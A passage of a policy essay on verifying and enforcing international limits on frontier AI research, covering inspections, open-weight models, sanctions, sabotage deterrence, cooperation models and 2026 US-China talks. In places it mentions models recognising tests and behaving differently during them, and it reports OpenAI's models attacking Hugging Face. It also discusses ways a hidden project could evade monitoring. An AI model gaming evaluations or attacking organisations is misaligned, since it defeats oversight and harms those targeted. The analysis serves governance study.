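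One of the best ideas in the catalogue is for inspectors at big data centres to review the code of each training run and refuse any that uses an unfamiliar method. Research needs few chips, so a secret group might develop a new method on a small hidden cluster, but large-scale training needs many, so the group would want a big data centre to make full use of it. The check would limit the damage, but the group could still use its discovery on its own chips, and inspectors would not learn who had done the research.

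Inspectors could also test whether a company's latest model is much better than its declared compute and methods should allow. A surprising score would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove that the declaration was false. Nobody can predict capabilities precisely from what goes into training, and models can recognise tests and may behave differently during them.

#### What is feasible

Whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements would be straightforward to introduce. Most checks on chip use still need development, and monitoring research would mean checking much smaller clusters than monitoring frontier training would. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, and ends the paper uncertain how easy verification would be. He makes a fair case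 that governments could catch a large project or a careless company, but a few skilled people with a rack of chips would probably escape notice unless one of them talked.

### When AI does the research

Monitoring researchers works only while AI research depends on them. AI agents already do a growing share of this research, and Scher expects them to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project today needs both experts and chips, but once AI can do the experts' work, the project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Such a project would be easier to start and would have far fewer employees who might have doubts, change jobs or speak to an inspector, so whistleblowers and interviews would become less useful.

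Inspectors would have to watch inference instead. Software could scan users' requests and a model's answers for signs of forbidden research. AI companies already scan for other misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons, but users can disguise their requests. It is also much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the scanning covers everything than to do the scanning. Chips could also be built to run only models on an approved list. The nearest precedent, software meant to stop people copying films and music, has a poor record.

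Automation does help inspectors in one respect, because constantly monitoring a program raises fewer serious moral and legal objections than constantly monitoring a person.

Preventing the development of models that can do AI research would be more reliable. Scher suggests that a treaty might limit computer code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research. This would leave many people who use AI to write ordinary software worse off, and no test can yet prove that a model lacks an ability. The rules also wouldn't affect existing models that can do AI research, so they would work best if governments adopted them before such models were widely available.

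### Two precedents from biology

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspectors. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no body to check compliance. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped create the convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that appeared to be civilian.

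In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president acknowledged the programme in 1992. Negotiators later spent years on a plan for inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared that they would expose its companies' secrets.

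This supports Scher's high ranking of whistleblowers, but the right one took about fifteen years to appear, and an AI project would need far less time than that. The convention also depends heavily on purpose, since it lets countries keep dangerous microbes for peaceful work such as developing vaccines. Purpose would help AI inspectors even less, because a cheaper way to train a medical model is often a cheaper way to train any model.

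Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves without a treaty. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched safety precautions to the estimated risk. Scher and colleagues note that the rules still prohibited some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

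Asilomar suggests that researchers will accept limits when respected colleagues propose them and when they can see how the work might resume. But the pause lasted only months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and almost no industry stood to lose money. Governments also paid for much of the research, so the US National Institutes of Health could make its 1976 guidelines a condition of funding. AI companies pay for their own work, and none stopped when a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause. A voluntary pause might still help establish what responsible researchers do not work on, which would make a later law easier to enforce.

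### Once something is public

A restriction on research fails permanently once the method is published, because nobody can make readers forget it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how, before the Second World War, physicists around Leo Szilard withheld results that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished measurement indicated that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

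American law made information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government. An AI treaty could require researchers in sensitive areas to submit papers for review before publication. AI methods would be harder to keep secret than bomb designs were, though, because an important method may be a few lines of code that an employee can remember and take to another company.

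Releasing a model's weights spreads its abilities as well as the ideas behind it. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), users can get around the safeguards of open-weight models with further training. Closed models are also easier to withdraw, because nobody can disable a model that people have already downloaded. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its newest models. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it could not check users' nationalities in real time.

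Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on an index of capabilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January at four months. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July the UK AI Security Institute estimated the gap in hacking at four to seven months. Developers may have stronger private models, so the gap between open-weight models and the most capable models could be wider.

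If the gap stays at three months, governments that see a dangerous ability in a closed model on sale today have until about March to stop anyone from releasing an open version. Treaties usually take years. Much of the gap is the time other companies take to train their own models, and a compute cap would slow them as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from elsewhere. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, and longer if it loses access to that knowledge. These numbers are specific to the paper's model, but they suggest that secrecy can delay followers from catching up during a pause.

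A ban on releasing model weights would hurt those who rely on open models. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build frontier models and cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. It also warns that an American ban would drive users to Chinese models. A ban that also covered China would solve that problem, but it would still leave these groups dependent on closed models. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but would give their developers the same duty as everyone else to reduce foreseeable risks. Under a treaty, governments could block the release of only those models that could do advanced AI research, provided that evaluators could identify them.

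Neither great power has gone that far. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that both had signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. By mid-October the United States had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist, according to the newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

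### Protecting lawful research

#### Free speech

American law would make it easier to stop a model's release than a paper's publication. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat secrecy rules for AI research as a prior restraint, an order that prevents speech in advance. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional unless the government shows a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. A paper that makes training 10 per cent cheaper would hardly meet that standard on its own, even if a hundred such papers together would be dangerous. A treaty would not solve the problem, because American courts do not let treaties override constitutional rights.

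The courts have never fully tested the nuclear secrecy law. In 1979, the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects algorithms but not model weights, and that a licensing system for releasing models would probably survive a legal challenge if Congress created it by law and gave developers fair procedures. A government that wanted rules soon would therefore do better to start by regulating training and release, where its legal case is stronger, than by restricting what scientists may write.

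#### Academic freedom

Universities would object that officials cannot know in advance which ideas will matter. The two-country draft addresses this by expressly permitting research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. That protects people who use AI more than people who study how learning works. The book's draft is harder to defend against this objection, because its restriction on every kind of AI beyond machine learning could extend to mathematics and brain science.

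Uncertainty about what is banned could deter as much research as the ban itself. The Research Controls division would answer researchers' questions, but the book's draft sets no deadline for its answers. The agency's head could also make emergency changes to the boundary of restricted research, as with compute thresholds, so a lawful project could become restricted from one day to the next. Negotiators could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for rulings, publishing the reasons for them where that is safe, and guaranteeing that nobody is punished for work done before a change.

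#### Privacy

Scher accepts that governments could misuse these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A state with the power to search researchers' computers and track their movements could easily use it to watch its critics among them. The safest response is to start with the least intrusive methods. A whistleblower hotline threatens few people's privacy, and software that reports only violations reveals less than an inspector reading everyone's messages. Monitoring people's whereabouts seems hard to justify, because a researcher's location reveals little about what a remote computer is doing.

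#### Safety research

Restrictions could also slow the safety research that a pause is meant to allow. Safety researchers need to study capable models, and some of their discoveries will make models more capable. If each project had to wait months for approval, a five-year pause might produce much less than five years of progress. Regulators who feared blame for even one dangerous paper would also have a strong incentive to reject projects.

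Supporters can reply that safety researchers would no longer have to keep up with a new generation of models every few months, and that the book's draft encourages governments to pay for their work. The controlled category could also let a sensitive project continue in a monitored laboratory while reviewers decided what it could publish. That would suit large institutes better than independent researchers, who often rely on open-weight models and on one another's published work. A treaty could help independent researchers by giving them access to monitored computers and letting safety projects begin unless a reviewer objected within a few weeks. Some useful ideas for improving AI would still get out, but a pause that also stopped safety research would lose its main benefit.

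## Responding to violations

Discovering a violation is useful only if somebody can stop it in time. A breakout is a party's attempt, secret or open, to build AI beyond the agreed limit before others can respond. It succeeds if the party finishes before the others can detect the violation, agree on a response and carry it out.

### The two clocks

MIRI's two-country draft gives a government up to five days to explain itself, then another 24 hours to open a suspected site. Inspectors might therefore not arrive for six days, even if someone noticed the violation at once and the council decided immediately. The state with 10,000 hidden H100s in the earlier example could pass the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

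That would be a violation but probably not yet a disaster, because MIRI tried to set the ceiling well below the danger level. Scher and colleagues therefore measure breakout time until the violator builds superintelligence. The hidden chips would need 29 days to train a dangerous model if it took 10²⁵ FLOP, and almost eight years if it took 10²⁷. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so the time available for a response is also unknown. A low ceiling helps partly because it makes a violation visible while the violator is still far from building superintelligence.

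### The ladder of responses

#### Consultation

Any member can ask another to explain something suspicious, such as a data centre whose power use has suddenly doubled. Asking takes almost no effort and can clear up innocent mistakes. But a guilty government can use the time before it answers to hide evidence, so a question puts pressure on it only if an inspection is likely to follow.

#### Challenge inspection

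During the 24 hours before a challenge inspection, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That makes it hard to remove thousands of chips, but not to delete files. The inspected government and the one that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. The draft allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one country, so a government could try to use them up with decoys.

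Inspectors cannot force their way in, so the threat of an inspection is credible mainly because other governments would treat a refusal as evidence of guilt. But under this draft, the United States and China can each veto an inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, order the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

#### Loss of chips

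The governments that host the main suppliers, including Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, could block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to a violator. The threat is credible because the United States already restricts sales to China. But a cutoff would work slowly, since the violator would keep the chips it has, and China can make some of its own.

Switching off existing chips would be much faster. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole monitored facility from one place, though this helps little if the violator's soldiers are guarding the building. Scher and colleagues mention several ways around this problem. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They could also put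 important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. Any of these would make the threat more credible, but few governments would want their economy to depend on computers that a rival can turn off.

#### Sanctions

Any government can restrict trade with a violator, freeze its assets or refuse visas to its officials. The UN Security Council can make sanctions binding on every country, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. If one of those two cheated, the other would have to rely on its own economic power and that of its allies. Each could do the other serious harm, as China showed in 2025 when it restricted exports of the rare-earth metals that American manufacturers need. But sanctions usually take months or years to work, and they also hurt the country imposing them.

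#### Sabotage

A few countries have intelligence agencies or military hackers who could sabotage a foreign AI project by corrupting its training data, making its chips fail or disabling its cooling. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Sabotage is a more credible threat than bombing because a government can do it secretly and deny it afterwards.

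#### Force

MIRI's draft is unusually explicit about military action. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, any member may take "Protective Actions", including air strikes on data centres. The member must normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. It must also publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it may not occupy territory permanently. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

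The council reviews the action only afterwards, and the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Members could consent to such strikes in advance, but that consent would not cover countries outside the agreement.

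A threat of force is believable against a small country with a few known data centres. It is much less believable against the United States or China, because a strike on either could start a nuclear war.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1993 it refused to let the IAEA inspect sites where intelligence suggested it was hiding evidence of plutonium production. A deal with the United States froze its known plutonium programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea has since carried out five more tests.

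The United States considered bombing North Korea's main reactor in 1994, but North Korea could have shelled Seoul in return. Sanctions on North Korea were weaker than they looked because China, the country's main trading partner, did not want its government to collapse. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

Iran has faced every level of response, up to military attack. Under pressure from sanctions, it agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme and accept close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran then began to exceed the limits. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* notes that shortly before the attack, the IAEA had confirmed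 that all of Iran's enrichment activities were still under safeguards.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has refused to let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The remaining plant is at Isfahan, and The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. PBS reported in February that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further.

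The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. By June, the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026). In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that a week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran to admit inspectors.

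Sanctions on Iran achieved most when it could have them lifted by accepting limits on its nuclear programme. Bombing set the programme back, but inspectors then knew much less about it. An attack on a data centre could have a similar result, because it would destroy the chips but not copies of the model stored elsewhere, and the government would probably expel the inspectors. North Korea shows the danger of waiting until a violator can deter a response. Thirteen years passed between its refusal of inspections and its first nuclear test, but an AI breakout might leave only months to respond.

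### Countries outside the agreement

A country that never joins the agreement has not violated it, and members have no right under it to inspect that country's data centres, but they can still decide what to sell it. Under the MIRI draft, members would deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them, and would restrict their access to members' cloud computing. Countries that joined could use AI chips under supervision, which would give those without their own chip industry a strong reason to join.

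This should work well against a country that has few chips, since building an advanced chip industry takes many years. A country that already had 10,000 chips would be harder to contain. It could start from an open-weight model, and members would have to find its chips without inspections. The draft encourages members to use their intelligence agencies for this but does not require it.

If a departing member refused to give up its large chip clusters, the others would face the same choice as with North Korea, but with less time. The draft would allow them to take Protective Actions against former members and countries that had never joined.

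### Why the response time shrinks

A country that catches its rival cheating can also respond by restarting its own AI development. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models how long two rivals would voluntarily keep a pause that relied on this threat.

One country leads and the other follows. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the spread of the leader's ideas. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less and less as the follower gets closer. In a simple version of the model, the follower's own research advances at a constant speed *a*, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap is *G* when the leader stops. Then:

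catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Because diffusion fades, the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. But both countries keep adding chips during a pause, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later can therefore do research faster. It catches up in 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and in 5.7 months if it starts after two years, even though its models are no closer to the leader's when it starts. The leader has to detect the cheating and restart within that time, which Gan calls the response window.

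#### The condition for cooperation

Each country can pause or secretly advance. Gan gives each possible result a value:

- *B* = 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival does not respond
- *C* = 2.5 if both pause
- *R* = 1.0 if both race
- *W* = 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

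Monitoring can change this. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would reveal a secret advance, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat that is caught ends up in a race and gets *R*, while one that escapes gets *B*. Pausing is at least as good as cheating if:

C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × R + e^(−mw) × B

This rearranges to m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(B − R)/(C − R)] measures the temptation to cheat. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. Each country pays η for each unit of *m*, and will not pay more than it gains by avoiding a race, so m ≤ (C − R)/η. Both requirements can hold only if:

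ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η

In words, the monitoring needed to deter cheating must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. If the countries differ, the left side applies to the one that is harder to deter and the right side to the one that is willing to pay less.

In Gan's main example, ξ is 0.383 and η is 27, so the window must be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this minimum after month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause.

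| Version of the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month when cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | Never |

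Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both countries. Cheaper monitoring lets them monitor more. In that case the result holds only up to month 31.8, because the pause would then end before a cheating follower could catch up.

#### What drives the results

These dates illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The speed of AI progress and the size of the gap come from an AI Futures Project scenario. The main example also assumes that the leader has a fixed 12-month window to break out and that being overtaken is decisive, even if the leader could later regain its lead.

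If compute doubled every three months instead of the assumed six, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. An agreement that limited new data centres as well as training could therefore last longer. Cooperation would also be harder to sustain between closer rivals. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is so soon that the pause would not begin at the assumed cost of monitoring.

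Cooperation can be sustained even when monitoring is not very good. At the start of the main example, a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter a rational government. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Raising the chance of detection to 90 per cent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

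Restarting AI development in response to a violation is also dangerous, because it brings back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Gan's main example assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In the underlying scenario the chance is 80 per cent, and the leader would at first rather let its rival cheat than race. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. Cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

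### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a treaty without a threat of force behind it would fail. They propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that countries would rather disable a rival's superintelligence project than wait. If one country controlled a superintelligence, it might dominate all the others, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. A government that expected its project to be disabled would have little reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation will arise by default, without long treaty negotiations, because large data centres are so hard to protect. Building them underground could take three to five times as long and would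 still not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

The threatened attacks would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. To keep a crisis from escalating, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain this sequence to one another, build data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect threats to restrain terrorists or extremist regimes, so they also propose tracking AI chips and keeping them from such groups.

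#### Unclear red lines

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as the equivalent for AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that a country could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack.

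*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that a red line need not be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit by shutting down the US power grid. The paper adds that, in most projections, rivals would have months or years to act between automated research and superintelligence. But a power grid failure is much easier to detect than a company's automation of its research. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks in seven months, with no obvious point at which a rival should have acted.

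#### Hidden projects

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a state cannot sabotage a project it does not know about. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government would need a credible threat to gain access, but cannot make one about something it cannot see. MIRI suggests drawing the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Sabotage would then be a way to enforce a compute limit.

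#### Whether sabotage would be enough

MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. A developer can go back to a saved copy of its model, and even Stuxnet probably reached only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never stopped them.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, critics at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, argue that a country loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it may as well continue and risk the project's destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of destruction is useful even if it fails to deter, because a country determined to continue would have to spend time and money protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else.

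#### Escalation

A government might attack too early because of bad intelligence, or the victim might retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became hard to hack or sabotage secretly, missile strikes would be the only option left and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Countries have good reasons to improve their security, if only to prevent the theft of their models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States also commit to specific responses to attacks on its AI systems. A rival's sabotage would then be more likely to start a larger conflict.

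Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race itself, and that attacks would be less likely under agreed rules than without them. They are probably right that rivals would consider sabotage anyway. But announcing the threat wouldn't necessarily make those rivals safer, particularly while neither side can reliably see what the other is building.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests making countries more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by reaching advanced AI first. In Gan's model, this would lower the value of a breakout and reduce the monitoring needed to prevent one. But resilience would help less if the rival lost control of its system, because other countries would then have to withstand the AI itself.

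## Getting governments to agree

Inspections and penalties matter only once governments have accepted a limit. A government deciding whether to accept one will weigh what it could gain by racing ahead against how dangerous it thinks a race would be, and consider whether its rivals are likely to stop too.

### When racing is the best choice

Suppose two rival states must each choose between racing to build more capable AI and limiting it. If one races while the other limits AI, the first gets 9 points, because it gains a decisive lead, and the other gets 2. Each gets 6 if both limit AI and 4 if both race. Suppose also that any race might end in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The points are invented, but they show how a government's view of the danger changes its best choice.

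| Choice, and the risk of catastrophe the state sees in a race | Expected points if the rival limits | Expected points if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race, no risk | 9 | 4 |
| Limit, no risk | 6 | 2 |
| Race, 50 per cent risk | 4.5 | 2 |
| Limit, 50 per cent risk | 6 | 1 |

A government that sees no risk does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Two such governments will both race and get 4 points each, although they could have had 6 each if neither had raced.

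At a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, a government does best to limit AI capabilities if its rival does and to race if its rival races. With these numbers, it should limit if it is more than 40 per cent confident that the rival will do the same. Fear of catastrophe therefore makes an agreement possible, but two frightened governments that distrust each other could still race.

The change comes at a risk of one in three, below which racing alone is worth more than 6 points. A government that puts the risk at 10 per cent expects 8.1 points from racing alone, so it will race, and a rival that knows this will race too, however worried it is. One sceptical government can therefore prevent an agreement. A state might even stop on its own if it thought a two-sided race was much more dangerous than a one-sided one. If it put the risks at 80 and 40 per cent respectively, limiting would be its best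 choice whatever its rival did.

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a related problem in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking less care. The less care the winner took, the more likely a disaster. In the model, the danger rises with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much each team minds a rival's victory compared with a disaster. It also rises when teams know more about one another's abilities, since a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to take less care to stay ahead. Governments designing inspections might therefore want them to show whether a rival is keeping the rules without showing how advanced its models are.

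### What each government wants

#### The United States

The United States has the most capable models and the most chips, so it would give up more than any other country under a ceiling that applied equally to all. Its government values this lead for military as well as economic reasons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Donald Trump also objects on grounds of sovereignty, and that objection would apply to an agreement that put foreign inspectors in American data centres.

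The administration does acknowledge the danger, though. Townhall's opinion article *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* notes that Bessent named weaponisation and runaway AI as two risks that demand the leaders' attention. In terms of the table, the question is whether officials think runaway AI is likely enough to outweigh the prize for winning.

#### China

China is behind, so it has more reason to want its rival to slow down, but not under a deal that would keep China behind. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that puts it permanently in second place. If a freeze at current levels were worth only 3 points to China instead of 6, China would prefer an open race, worth 4, unless it put the risk of catastrophe above 25 per cent.

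Past arms treaties suggest that this fear is realistic. In 1922, Japan accepted a naval treaty that allowed it three large warships for every five that the United States or Britain had. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio for years, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The U.S. Congress also objected when a 1972 agreement let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States, and it called for equal numbers in any future treaty.

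A common ceiling that both countries could reach would avoid this problem, although the United States would have to let China catch up. The American lead is short, since the best Chinese open-weight model trails the best public closed models by about three months. But three months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself rapidly, and the people who expect that are the most likely to want a limit.

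Experts disagree about whether China would keep its promises. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* describes China's willingness to make and honour robust AI safety commitments as low, even though China has long sought a dialogue. Chinese officials have their own reasons for suspicion. When the Townhall writer told a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". The full headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) adds that each country sees the other as the problem.

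#### The European Union

The European Union makes few frontier models, so it would lose less than the United States from a limit on the most capable systems. It already regulates these models and has officials who examine developers' safety work. It also has some leverage, because ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, is Dutch.

However, the EU is trying to catch up. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, partly to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. A strict cap on compute might leave these centres half-used. The EU also has limited authority over defence. Its AI Act does not cover military systems, and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. France, for example, could object to inspections of its military computers even if EU officials supported them.

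The European approach has produced one binding treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, but it does not limit AI capabilities or cover national defence. Governments found it easier to agree on principles that did little to reduce their military power.

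#### States without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier AI developer to restrain. Any catastrophe would harm them too, but they also worry that richer countries will use safety as an excuse to keep the technology for themselves. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Roytburg interprets this partly as a criticism of American chip export controls.

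China has made use of that worry. In July 2026 it launched its World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, including Pakistan but no major Western democracy. China presents it as an alternative to letting a few American companies dominate AI.

Depending on other countries' models also creates practical problems. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's models attacked the company in July, his staff tried to defend it with closed American models. Those models' safeguards blocked the staff, so they used an open Chinese model. A country that cannot build its own models could face the same problem if its hospitals or power grid were attacked. It would want a guarantee of access before it agreed to limits on open-weight models.

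### The talks of 2026

The American and Chinese leaders had one earlier agreement to build on. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026).

#### May: Beijing

Before Trump travelled to Beijing in May, an American official said that the two governments might open a channel of communication on AI, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails". Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* objected that no such standard exists. Bessent was more specific, saying that talks would cover ways to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals or terrorists, Semafor reported. Both governments could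 want that without accepting any limits on themselves.

#### September: New York and Washington

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That same week, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for what the Chinese commerce ministry called the countries' first dialogue on AI, though American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

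Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. That morning, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the US Department of Justice. Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) contrasts his remarks with Trump's support for unfettered development.

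The White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Despite its name, the dialogue is not specifically about AI that far exceeds human abilities, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

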